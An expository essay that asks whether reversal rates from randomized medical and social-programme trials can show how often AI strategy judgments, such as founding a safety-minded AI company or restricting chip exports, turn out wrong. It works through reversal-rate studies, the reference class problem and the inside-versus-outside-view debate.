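# Can reversal rates from randomized trials tell us how often AI strategy judgments are wrong?

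## The argument from trials to AI strategy

People who worry about where AI is heading sometimes have to decide on large actions that they cannot rehearse or repeat, such as founding an AI company or cutting a rival country off from advanced chips. Each decision involves an AI strategy judgment, the belief that taking the action leads to a better outcome from AI development than not taking it. Doctors and social policymakers hold similar beliefs about drugs and school programmes. Researchers have tested many of those beliefs in randomized trials, and a good number failed. Some writers infer that AI strategy judgments, which nobody can test this way, must be wrong at least as often.

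### What a trial measures

Suppose a depressed patient takes a new treatment and feels better some months later. The treatment may deserve no credit, because about a third of untreated depression cases clear up within six months anyway. What matters is the difference between what happens with the treatment and what would have happened without it. Harrer, Cuijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, write this as

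τᵢ = Yᵢ(T = 1) − Yᵢ(T = 0)

where Yᵢ is the outcome for person i, T = 1 means that the person gets the treatment and T = 0 means that the person goes without. Only one of the two outcomes ever comes about, so nobody can measure the effect on a single person. A randomized trial gets round the problem with numbers. Researchers let chance decide who receives the treatment, and if the groups are large enough they will resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. The untreated group then shows roughly how the treated group would have fared, and the gap between the two averages estimates the average effect.

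"Compared with not acting" therefore always means compared with what would have happened without the action, not with how things stood before. Some patients recover without treatment, and if a company is never founded, the people it would have hired work somewhere else.

The sign of an effect is whether the total difference an action makes is good or bad. The online quiz *Social interventions gone wrong* has examples of both. Nurses who visited low-income first-time mothers reduced child abuse and injuries. In the "Scared Straight" programme, prisoners serving life sentences tried to frighten juveniles away from crime. Over 30 US jurisdictions copied it, but several randomized trials showed that it made the children more likely to offend. Judging the total difference can require looking at more than one outcome. A federal after-school programme left pupils' academic results unchanged but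 made their behaviour worse, so anyone who looked only at grades would have missed the harm. Many trials end in a null result, with no clear difference in either direction. This doesn't prove that there was no effect, since, as Harrer and colleagues point out, most mental health trials are too small to detect even the main effect being studied.

The argument also uses expected value, which is the average of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An action with a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 10 units of harm has an expected value of 7 minus 3, or plus 4. If the possible harm were 30 units instead, the expected value would be 7 minus 9, or minus 2, even though the action would still be more likely to help than to hurt.

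### Three judgments out of reach of trials

The first example is the judgment that raising public alarm about AI makes things go better. Campaigners hope that a worried public will push companies and governments towards caution, but the same alarm could persuade a government that AI is too powerful to leave to its rivals, and so speed up the race. An experimenter can show an advertisement to a random half of a sample and ask about their opinions a week later, but that only tests whether the advertisement changes opinions. Testing whether changed opinions lead to safer AI would require many separate publics, some alarmed and some not, each with its own AI industry. If AI turns out well decades from now, campaigners will credit the alarm and sceptics will say that it would have turned out well anyway, and neither will have seen what would have happened without the alarm.

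Founding a safety-minded AI company, as former OpenAI employees did in 2021 with Anthropic, raises the same difficulty. Such a company might study dangerous systems at first hand and show competitors that careful practice is affordable, but adding another strong competitor might also make everyone hurry. Because a new company changes the behaviour of all the others in the industry, no unaffected firms remain to serve as a comparison group. Determining whether the company did more good than harm would therefore require knowing what its rivals would have built without it. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to make that assessment.

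Export restrictions on AI chips are the most concrete of the three. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls in November 2026. BIS (2026) says the extension is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries. The rule also requires licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up elsewhere.

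That list of five countries shows why randomly choosing which countries to restrict would not produce a usable trial, even if a government agreed to it. Trial analysis assumes that treating one unit does not affect the others, which *A survey of methodologies on causal inference methods in meta-analyses of randomized controlled trials* lists among the core assumptions for identifying a causal effect. Chip restrictions violate this assumption because buyers in a restricted country turn to its neighbours.

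Even the near-term effect of the export controls is hard to judge. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they draw, reached China despite the controls. Some observers think the controls have the opposite of their intended effect. Castellano (2026), writing for investors in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, suggests that they may be helping Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers in a way that subsidies never could. Sales figures may settle part of that argument in a few years, but they will not settle whether the world ended up safer than it would have been with free trade in chips, because that depends on how the whole development of AI turns out and how it would have turned out without the controls.

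### The inference, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. In randomized trials, a sizeable share of the interventions that informed people favoured turned out not to help.
2. AI strategy judgments rest on the same kind of reasoning: a plausible story about causes, expert opinion, and evidence that falls short of a trial.
3. No trial or other feedback weeds out the bad AI strategy judgments.
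4. Nothing known pushes the rate of error the other way, below the rate in trials.

So at least that share of AI strategy judgments is wrong.

If people who think about AI strategy reason much as programme designers do, we would expect them to err about as often. The conclusion includes the words "at least" because AI strategy lacks feedback, meaning information about the outcome that reaches the decision-maker in time to correct the judgment. A trial rate describes practices at the time of testing. Doctors can then drop the practices that fail, so their remaining beliefs should be more accurate, while a mistaken belief about AI strategy can survive for as long as it sounds convincing. The fourth premise has to rule out any offsetting advantage in AI strategy, so one good example of such an advantage would be enough to weaken it.

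Favoured interventions often disappoint when tested. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials and found 396 reversals, which are established practices that prove no better than an earlier or lesser one. For social programmes, 80,000 Hours consulted three evaluation specialists in *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don't work?* and roughly guessed that over 80% of individual projects fail to deliver a reasonable effect for their cost when researchers test them in trials of adequate size. It also guessed that 1 to 10% have negative effects.

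The gap between those two figures matters for the conclusion. Someone who believes that an action improves the outcome is, strictly speaking, wrong if it makes no difference. But the social-programme figures support only something like the claim that most AI strategy is wasted effort, not the very different claim that most of it backfires. Acting can also still be worthwhile when the failure rate is high. 80,000 Hours also concludes that a programme picked at random probably does some good on average, because a few work very well and make up for the many that do little.

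### Wildeford's essay on unproven causes

An early version of the argument came from within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and time do the most good. In *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes (and you should be too)*, Wildeford (2013) argued with people in Oxford who wanted to put existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Wildeford agreed that the far future matters most and that people can influence it, but doubted whether anyone can do so reliably.

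The essay opens with three arguments that sound like common sense. Cultural exchange between the US and China creates goodwill and so makes nuclear war less likely. Papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, help to make such an AI benevolent. Economic growth leaves people better equipped for whatever comes. Wildeford then looks at how common sense has done where it could be checked, starting with the quiz that includes Scared Straight. The correct answer to two of its eight questions is that the programme helped, to four that it had no effect, and to two that it made things worse. Wildeford reports that people very rarely do well on it. A later quiz used ten programmes from the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews research on social interventions. WestEd, a research organization with two projects among the ten, reports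 more than 100 original test takers. The average score is four out of ten, and MacAskill, in *Quiz*, describes people as barely better than monkeys at this kind of guessing.

These quizzes are decent evidence that readers can judge little from a short description about whether a programme works, but poor evidence for any particular rate. The eight questions were chosen for a page about interventions "gone wrong", and a quarter of the answers are harmful effects, well above the 1 to 10% that 80,000 Hours later guessed for social projects generally. The players also read only a paragraph about each programme, so they knew less about it than the people who designed it.

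Wildeford's other evidence comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which scrutinized several impressive estimates. GiveWell doubted the claim that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure blindness for $50. GiveWell's own estimate was that the health charity VillageReach saved a life for under $1,000, but after repeated revisions it was no longer sure that VillageReach had any impact. For deworming, the estimated cost of one extra year of healthy life rose from $3.41 to $326.43.

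GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* traces the $3.41 figure to a major report on health priorities that the Gates Foundation had funded. Almost all of the benefit in the calculation came from curing a cognitive impairment caused by one type of worm. The calculation counted children at risk of the impairment as children who had it, which inflated the number of cases about twentyfold, and then assigned the cases expected among a million children to a group of 208,530. It also used a severity weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024, because two entries in an official table were swapped. GiveWell found five errors in all, and its estimate was at various points $23.92, $256 and $529 before it reached the corrected figure.

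Wildeford doesn't mention that GiveWell considered $326.43 too high, partly because the original calculation had ignored long-term benefits, and gave a best estimate of $30 to $80. That is still roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost, a large error for a report with so many specialists behind it. But the correction changed only the size of the estimated benefit, not its sign, and GiveWell still called deworming "highly promising".

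Wildeford extends the argument from these cases to existential risk, asking why the disappointments should stop where the calculations are even less rigorous. Wildeford argues that experts predict poorly when they get no feedback, and that the far future offers none. This is close to the third premise above. Wildeford also comes close to the fourth, granting that some biases, such as a dislike of unknown odds, make people too dismissive of speculative causes, but expecting the biases in favour of those causes to be stronger. One bias in their favour is that people underestimate how quickly a long chain of likely steps becomes unlikely. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only 35%. Wildeford does not measure how the opposing biases balance out.

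Wildeford concludes that the impact of speculative causes will probably prove "much lower" than their supporters say and that nobody can estimate it reliably, but does not claim that a given share of them does harm. The essay illustrates the problem with a lottery ticket that costs $2 and might win $100, at odds somewhere between 1 in 150 and 1 in 10. The expected result lies anywhere from a loss of $1.33 to a gain of $8, so the buyer cannot tell whether the ticket is a good bet, but can lose at most $2. Similarly, a donation to a useless project loses only the money, which could have bought something better. A new AI company or a chip restriction, however, could leave the world worse off than if nobody had acted, and neither the lottery example nor the deworming estimate shows how often that happens.

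Wildeford's practical advice fits this more modest conclusion. The essay advised donors to fund projects that would help them learn something about what works, where such projects exist, and otherwise to fund interventions with a proven record. Wildeford planned to go back to giving to GiveWell's top charities. A decade later, in a question-and-answer thread titled *AMA*, Wildeford (2023) reported being "pretty focused on mitigating AI risk". MATS's profile page, *Peter Wildeford*, now lists Wildeford as a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and head of policy at the AI Policy Network.

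## What a reversal rate counts

Wildeford's examples show that well-regarded interventions can disappoint, but not how often. Rates are available in medicine, where several teams of researchers have gone through leading journals and counted the established practices that failed in randomized trials. Their rates range from 4% to 54%, depending on the total they divide by and what they count as a failure, so anyone applying one of these rates to AI strategy needs to know how it was calculated.

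### From 7,036 articles to 396 reversals

The review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues covers JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. An earlier study had covered the previous decade of the New England Journal. The three journals published 7,036 original articles in those years, of which 3,017 reported a randomized trial of a medical practice. A practice could be a drug, an operation, a screening test or a way of organizing care.

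The team then asked of each trial whether doctors already used the practice outside research, and whether the result favoured it. In 1,373 trials the practice was new, so these trials could not produce a reversal because doctors had nothing to give up. Another 1,229 trials tested established practices and had positive or inconclusive results. The remaining 415 tested established practices and had negative results. For each of these, the team looked for a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on one question, and dropped 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial. The other 396 are the reversals.

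Herrera-Perez and colleagues report them as 6% of all articles and 13% of all trials. Neither percentage shows how often a practice that doctors already use fails when someone tests it. More than half of the articles did not report a trial of a medical practice at all, and almost half of the trials concerned novel practices. Without the novel practices, the total is 1,229 + 415 = 1,644 trials, and

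396 / 1,644 ≈ 24%.

A stricter count includes only the 209 reversals that a systematic review has confirmed, which gives 209 / 1,644, or about 13%. Reversals also make up about 13% of all trials, but the match is a coincidence. The stricter figure is probably too low, because some of the other reversals may also hold up. The systematic review was inconclusive for 109 of them, and the other 78 had no review.

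The paper mislabels each journal's share of the 396 reversals as the percentage of that journal's trials that were reversals. These figures range from 29% for the Lancet (113 / 396) to 39% for JAMA (154 / 396). The true percentages of trials must be much lower.

### Other counts, other totals

The earlier study, *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013), found a much higher rate. It reviewed 2,044 articles that the New England Journal of Medicine published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. These 363 trials and other studies reversed the practice about as often as they reaffirmed it, in 146 cases (40.2%) and 138 cases (38.0%) respectively, and the other 79 were inconclusive.

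As a share of all 1,344 articles on medical practice, however, the rate falls to 11%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues call their own 13% slightly higher than the rate in the older study, which covered a single journal. But as a share of tests of established practice, the rates are 40% in the older study and 24% in the newer one. These rates differ more because the older study classed only 27% of its articles as tests of established practice, while the newer one classed 54% of its trials that way.

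A loose definition of "established" may explain part of the difference between the two rates. One of the journal's referees asked whether the 2019 paper's definition was too permissive, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues replied that it might be. They had accepted any practice that a guideline recommended or that they could show someone used outside a trial, so actual use might range from occasional to nearly universal. The journals and years also differ, and the published totals don't show how much each difference contributes. This is a problem for the argument about AI, because an AI strategy judgment can also be anything from a near-consensus to the opinion of a few people, and it is unclear which rate would apply to which kind of judgment.

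*Evidence Reversal* (Qureshi, 2017), a master's thesis, provides a third count, again from the New England Journal of Medicine. It found 611 randomized trials of established practices from 2000 to 2016 and classed 54% of them as reversals, an even higher rate. It counted every trial as either a reversal or a reaffirmation, with no inconclusive group. Dropping the 79 inconclusive results from the 2013 study raises that study's rate to 146 / 284, or 51%, so the treatment of unclear results probably accounts for much of the difference.

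Cancer medicine is at the low end. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, applied nearly the same method to three oncology journals and found 64 reversals among 1,542 trials, which they report as 4%. They take this as a sign that most cancer practices in use have good evidence behind them. But 1,047 of those trials tested novel treatments. Among the 495 trials of established practices, the rate is 13%, and it covers only practices that someone has tested.

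| Study | Total | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 7,036 articles | 396 | 6% |
| | 3,017 trials of medical practices | 396 | 13% |
| | 1,644 trials of established practices | 396 | 24% |
| | same, confirmed reversals only | 209 | 13% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 articles on medical practice | 146 | 11% |
| | 363 tests of established practice | 146 | 40% |
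| Qureshi | 611 trials of established practices | about 330 | 54% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 1,542 cancer trials | 64 | 4% |
| | 495 trials of established cancer practices | 64 | 13% |

These rates all concern things doctors were already doing, while many AI strategy judgments concern things nobody has done yet, such as starting a new kind of AI organization. The 2013 study also has a figure for new practices. Of 981 articles that examined one, 756 found it better than the existing standard and 165, or 17%, found it no better. The 17% is almost certainly too low, since researchers often leave failed trials unpublished. Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published.

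Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, counted withdrawn recommendations rather than failed trials. They compared successive editions of 129 guidelines on digestive and liver disease and found 11 recommendations, spread over 10 guidelines, that a medical society had withdrawn without replacing them. Since a guideline usually contains many recommendations, the share reversed must be very small. But societies mostly change recommendations when new evidence appears, and many recommendations in this field rest on weak evidence, so a low count may mean only that few people have checked them. Trial-based rates, by contrast, overstate how often practices are wrong if researchers tend to test the ones they already doubt.

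Unexpectedly, one of the 11 cases may have involved wrongly withholding a treatment. A 2005 guideline had treated morbid obesity as a reason to refuse a liver transplant. The 2013 edition relaxed this after a study suggested that the severity of the liver disease, rather than the obesity, raised the risk.

Later evidence can also reverse trial results. Ruchon and colleagues, in *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, followed up 408 trials relevant to family doctors and found that later evidence had contradicted 35 of them, or 9%, after 12 to 17 years. In 18 cases, a treatment that had looked good no longer did. In the other 17, the original result was null, and a treatment that had seemed no better than its alternative turned out to be better.

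### When a trial counts as a failure

Most of the reversals in these counts are null results. The 2019 review by Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal, or if it measured an important outcome, such as survival or quality of life, and failed to show that the practice was statistically superior to an earlier or lesser standard. The practice did not have to do worse than the alternative.

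One of the review's examples is breast cancer screening for women in their forties. Researchers assigned about 161,000 women aged 39 to 41 to either yearly mammograms or usual care. After nearly 11 years, the death rate from breast cancer was 17% lower in the screening group. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. Because that range includes zero effect, the trial had not demonstrated a benefit, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues list it as a reversal, even though its best estimate was that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer.

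There may be good reasons not to screen women of that age. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded that a woman's chance of benefiting from screening is small at best, and ten times smaller than her risk of serious harm from overdiagnosis, the detection and treatment of cancers that would never have caused her problems. But that argument is based on the harms of screening and does not follow from the null result on deaths.

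Nicotine patches for pregnant smokers are a similar case. In the trial on the list, 9.4% of the women with real patches gave up smoking, against 7.6% of those with dummy patches, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A later Cochrane review put the improvement in quitting at about 40% across all trials, but found some evidence that the advantage disappears in the trials with dummy patches, which are less open to bias. Nobody is sure yet whether the patches work, but the list of 396 reversals includes them.

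This rule could count many effective practices as reversals. As a rough calculation, suppose that all 1,644 established practices worked and that every trial had an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, a common target when researchers plan a trial. One trial in five would miss the benefit, producing about 329 apparent failures, which is close to the 396 reversals counted. Some of the practices surely don't work, and systematic reviews, which draw on more patients than any single trial, confirmed 209 of the reversals. Missed benefits therefore probably explain at most the remaining 187. Still, a reversal rate of 24% does not mean that 24% of practices are useless.

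Some reversals are findings about value for money. When a trial compared two established treatments, the more expensive one had to show a benefit to count as a success. Other reversals are findings about a cheaper or gentler alternative. In a trial of patients with arthritis and a torn meniscus (a piece of cartilage in the knee), those who had surgery and those who started with physical therapy could move about equally well six months later. This result is important because, by one estimate, more than 465,000 Americans have the operation each year. It shows that patients can start with physical therapy and do about as well, but it doesn't show that the operation achieves nothing.

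Herrera-Perez and colleagues also used the label "inconclusive" narrowly. They told their referees that they kept it mainly for trials with conflicting outcomes. Their example is alteplase, a stroke drug that, by their account, lengthened survival without improving patients' ability to function. They counted trials that found no clear difference as negative.

Another difficulty is that trials report averages, and a treatment with no average benefit may still help some people a great deal. The lung cancer drugs erlotinib and gefitinib came into use after a trial found a small improvement in survival, but several later trials found none. As Haslam and colleagues recount, further research showed that the drugs worked in patients whose tumours had particular mutations in the EGFR gene. A reviewer who considered only the trials that found no benefit would have rejected a treatment that needed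 to be targeted at the right patients.

A simple rule was probably unavoidable with 3,017 trials to review, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of their 2019 review. They relied on each trial's own authors to say whether the result was positive, and they did not assess the quality of the systematic reviews they used as a check. They covered only three prestigious journals, whose editors may have preferred surprising results. Those three took 7,000 hours of work, and there wasn't enough funding to add a fourth. They also expect others to reclassify some of their cases.

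The 396 reversals are trials rather than separate practices, a limit the paper does not mention. Its 20 published examples include heart bypass surgery on a beating heart twice, from two different trials, so the number of distinct practices that failed must be somewhat smaller than 396.

### Failing to help and doing harm

Those two bypass trials also disagreed. In one, with about 2,200 patients, those whose surgeons operated on a beating heart were 28% more likely to die within five years than those who had the conventional operation. The other had more than twice as many patients and found similar rates of death and serious complications in both groups. The harm in the first trial and the null result in the second each counted as one reversal. Herrera-Perez and colleagues told their referees that some practices had done statistically significant harm, and that they had coded these practices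 as negative, like the rest.

The published total therefore can't be split into useless and harmful practices, but the 20 examples give an idea of the mix. About four of the practices did clearly worse on an important outcome: the bypass operation, an eye implant for inflammation, an automatic chest-compression machine for cardiac arrest, and wearable activity trackers for weight loss. Hormone therapy after menopause had a complicated mixture of benefits and risks. The other fifteen showed no clear advantage on the main outcome, although several had extra side effects. For example, compression stockings for stroke patients did not prevent blood clots and raised the rate of adverse events from 1% to 5%.

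If a fifth of all 396 reversals were harmful in this sense, that would be about 80 trials, or 5% of the tests of established practice. This is only a guess at the scale, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues chose the 20 examples for variety, not at random. The estimate also counts a practice as harmful if it did worse than some other treatment. The people with activity trackers still lost 3.5 kg, though those who recorded their progress on a website lost 5.9 kg. The bypass trial also didn't compare surgery with no surgery.

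The most useful source on harm compared with little or no treatment is a study of Cochrane reviews. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) drew a random sample of 2,428 reviews and kept the 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. They left out comparisons with another active treatment, since that treatment might not work either.

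Their main result is that only 87 interventions, or 5.6%, had high-quality evidence of a benefit that the reviewers also accepted. For most of the other 94%, the evidence was of moderate, low or very low quality, so it doesn't settle whether they work.

The figures on harm are more relevant here. The reviews gave numbers on harm for 577 of the 1,567 interventions, and 127 of those showed statistically significant harm. That is 8% of all the interventions, the percentage in the paper's abstract, or 22% of the 577. The 8% is right only if the 990 interventions without data did no harm. The 22% applies to all the interventions only if the 577 were typical, which is doubtful because researchers tend to look for harm where they expect it. Drugs made up about half of all the interventions but three-quarters of those with data on harm.

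Even the 22% counts harms without weighing them against benefits, so it is not a rate of sign reversal. Howick and colleagues recorded the first adverse outcome that each review listed, so a drug that saves lives but causes nausea would count as harmful. Deaths are a better measure of an intervention's overall effect, but the numbers are small. Death was the first harm listed for 40 interventions, and 2 of them significantly increased it.

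In social policy, the contrast between disappointment and harm is sharper. The website Straight Talk on Evidence counts 13 times that the US government commissioned large randomized trials of entire federal programmes. Eleven of the 13 (85%) had disappointing results, although some activities the programmes funded did seem to work. But 80,000 Hours guessed that only 1 to 10% of social projects have negative effects. Scared Straight is one of these, and a review of nine trials quoted in GiveWell's *Social Programs That Just Don't Work* found it worse than "doing nothing at all".

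Someone deciding whether to found an AI company or restrict chip exports must likewise ask whether acting would be worse than not acting. John Ioannidis, one of Howick's co-authors, asked a similar question about medicine in a 2013 editorial, which LITFL's *Medical Reversal* lists as "How Many Contemporary Medical Practices Are Worse Than Doing Nothing or Doing Less?" The 24% and 40% rates mostly concern doing less, since they show how often doctors could have used a simpler or older treatment without any demonstrated loss to their patients. The nearest published figure for doing nothing is the 8 to 22% from Howick and colleagues, because their comparison groups received a placebo, usual care or no treatment. The share of practices that do more harm than good overall is presumably lower, unless many serious harms went unmeasured.

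## When one class of cases can stand in for another

Even a perfectly accurate reversal rate for medicine would describe only medical practices. Applying it to AI strategy assumes that founding an AI company or restricting chip sales is a case of the same kind. Whether that assumption is justified is an old problem in probability theory, and it has no general solution.

### One event, many classes

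A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequencies someone uses to judge a new case. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that any thing or event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) gives a medical example in which 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years. A woman in that population may have diabetes, smoke, or be an athlete. Each of those groups has its own heart attack rate, and no study has followed people who match her in every respect.

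Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, define the problem exactly. A case e belongs to two classes, S₁ and S₂, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome F has a different frequency in each:

Pr(F | S₁) ≠ Pr(F | S₂)

The data then give two probabilities for e and no way to choose between them. The condition that neither class contains the other matters because there would otherwise be a good case for using the smaller class.

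The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, illustrates the rule with a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, Flint's chance of having them is 5%, unless there is a reliable figure for dachshunds, which should then be used instead. But suppose that 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to the age of twelve, and nobody has figures for dachshunds. Flint belongs to both classes, and neither is narrower than the other. Reichenbach advised forming no judgment in such cases, but Thorn finds it reasonable to say that Flint's probability of reaching twelve is between 40% and 60%.

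A narrow class can also mislead. The narrowest class contains only Flint, and its frequency is either 0 or 1, but we can't tell which until we know the outcome. A class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve is narrower than the class of all dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but that is no reason to expect Flint to die before twelve.

AI strategy is a harder case than Flint. The narrow class, safety-minded AI companies, has a handful of members, and nobody knows yet whether any of them made the outcome of AI development better. Flint belongs to a class with good statistics, small dogs, but a chip restriction isn't a medical practice. A class wide enough to hold both would be something like "actions that informed people expected to help", and researchers have sampled only the part of it where randomization is possible. Thorn's range doesn't help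 much either, because the medical rates run from 4% to 54% and 80,000 Hours' guess for the share of social projects that disappoint is over 80%.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that we can't usefully avoid the reference class problem by treating probability as a personal degree of belief, or credence, rather than a frequency. If a person's credences only have to be consistent with one another, the problem disappears, but we have no reason to trust them. As Devanesan notes, someone could then consistently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow. If credences must also fit the evidence, the problem returns, because the person has to decide which frequencies count as evidence about the case. Hájek made similar arguments against other interpretations, including the view that probabilities are physical tendencies. His partial remedy was to treat every probability as conditional.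 The probability that a company does harm given that it is a start-up, and the probability given that it is a move in an arms race, can then both be correct. But the founders still have to choose which one to act on, and Hájek conceded that this part of the problem remains.

Devanesan doesn't reject single-case estimates altogether, since everyday life depends on them. The problem arises when several causes matter and nobody knows how they combine. A doctor may know what each of two drugs does alone, but can't work out the effect of taking both from that if the drugs could reinforce or cancel each other. An AI company that does safety research while competing to build stronger systems seems to present the same problem, because the effects of the two activities may also interact.

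### What more data can settle

Roth and Tolbert's own contribution is to show that the problem shrinks when there are many predictions and outcomes to check them against. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both are right on average for every group anyone has checked, such as older or diabetic patients, yet they disagree about many individual patients. The procedure for reconciling them is as follows.

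1. Collect the patients on whom the models differ by more than some margin, and separate those for whom the first model gives the higher figure from those for whom the second does.
2. Take whichever group is large enough to measure. The models' average predictions for it differ by more than the margin, so they can't both match the share of these patients who actually came back.
3. Correct the model that is wrong about this group. This lowers its average squared error.
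4. Repeat until the models agree on nearly all patients. The process must end, because squared error can't fall below zero.

If one model gives a group of patients an average chance of readmission of 20%, another gives 40%, and 38% are readmitted, the first model needs correcting. The group on which the models disagree is the reference class that can resolve the disagreement. In Roth and Tolbert's numerical example, bringing the two models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases, which is feasible for a hospital system or an insurer.

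Step 2 requires observed outcomes, and AI strategy has none of the relevant kind. Two analysts who put the chance that chip restrictions backfire at 20% and 60% can't collect a few thousand similar restrictions and count how many backfired. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that their method does not solve the problem of the single case.

They illustrate the single case with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he paid is 1% based on all attendees, 90% based on the scouts and 67% based on the Canadians. But the numbers given settle the question. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians add up to eleven, and only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, which only Alfred is. Information about how the classes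 overlap resolves the puzzle, rather than a decision about which class is most relevant. We have no comparable information about the classes an AI company belongs to.

### Four classes for one company

A safety-minded AI company resembles a charitable programme, because its founders say they want to benefit other people. On that view, 80,000 Hours' guesses for social projects would apply to such companies. Most would achieve little for their cost and perhaps 1 to 10% would do harm, so the main worry would be waste.

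The AI company is also a start-up, and many start-ups close within a few years, so this class suggests that it will probably disappear before it has much influence. But investors measure failure financially. An AI company that goes bankrupt does little good or harm, and critics fear one that succeeds and makes its competitors hurry. Even an exact start-up failure rate therefore doesn't show whether the company's effect on the world will be good or bad.

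If the company is a move in an arms race, its effect depends mainly on how rivals respond. They may speed up in response to each new competitor, in which case the founders' good intentions hardly matter and harm could be the usual result. But if another firm would have taken the same place anyway, a careful founder may be better than whoever would have founded that firm. Arms races are few, and historians can't observe what would have happened without a particular move, so this class gives reasons to worry about harm but no usable rate.

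The company looks better when compared with scientific institutions. One discovery can justify a research institute's whole cost, so a low success rate would be compatible with a large average benefit. But the findings also spread to everyone, including people who use them to build more dangerous systems.

The company belongs to all four classes, and none of them contains the others. Failure also means something different in each class. A programme fails when it doesn't help its clients, a start-up when it runs out of money, an arms-race move when it provokes a worse response, and an institute when it discovers nothing. Averaging the four rates would therefore combine measures of different things. The choice of class is also easy to abuse, since the company's supporters will naturally compare it to research institutes and its opponents will compare it to arms races.

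### The dispute over the outside view

Still, people who ignore reference classes often forecast badly. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this the inside view, in which people predict from their own plans and scenarios. People who take the outside view set the details aside and look at how similar cases turned out.

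In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how he learned the difference. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated how long the draft would take, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. A few minutes earlier, he had given an optimistic estimate like everyone else, without connecting it to what he knew about other teams. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but no school ever used it.

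Planners of large projects have since turned the idea into a routine method called reference class forecasting. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 as an addition to traditional methods. A planner of a new road or railway can consult the recorded costs of many finished ones.

Kahneman makes modest claims for the outside view. He calls the accuracy of the textbook forecast a fluke, says the method gives a rough idea "if the reference class is properly chosen", and treats the rate as a starting point to adjust using other information. Someone who argues from trials could reasonably treat the reversal rate as a starting point for thinking about AI strategy too, but they would still need to show that the trials are a properly chosen reference class.

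Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objected to people who use the outside view far from the conditions in which it has worked. Students who expect to finish an essay ten days early, but finished their earlier essays one day early, will probably finish one day early again. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from the same barrel. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, roughly the same forces are at work, and nobody has chosen the past cases by a different criterion.

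Forecasts about advanced AI did not meet that standard. One writer classed the belief that AI would transform the world with other beliefs in a coming new world, which had allegedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared the transformation to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have proposed a third class, containing the origin of life and the beginning of human design, which would suggest that anyone who expects continuity is badly mistaken. The essay calls this "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and settle for weak, vague predictions.

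Hanson replied in the comments that the essay was unfair to him, since he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length and hadn't tried to end the debate with one projection. He also thought the two views differed only in degree, because both rely on abstractions and what matters is how well experience supports them. This second point is more useful for judging AI strategy. Rejecting the medical reference class doesn't make a causal story about racing companies more reliable, because concepts such as "race dynamics" also have little record of successful prediction.

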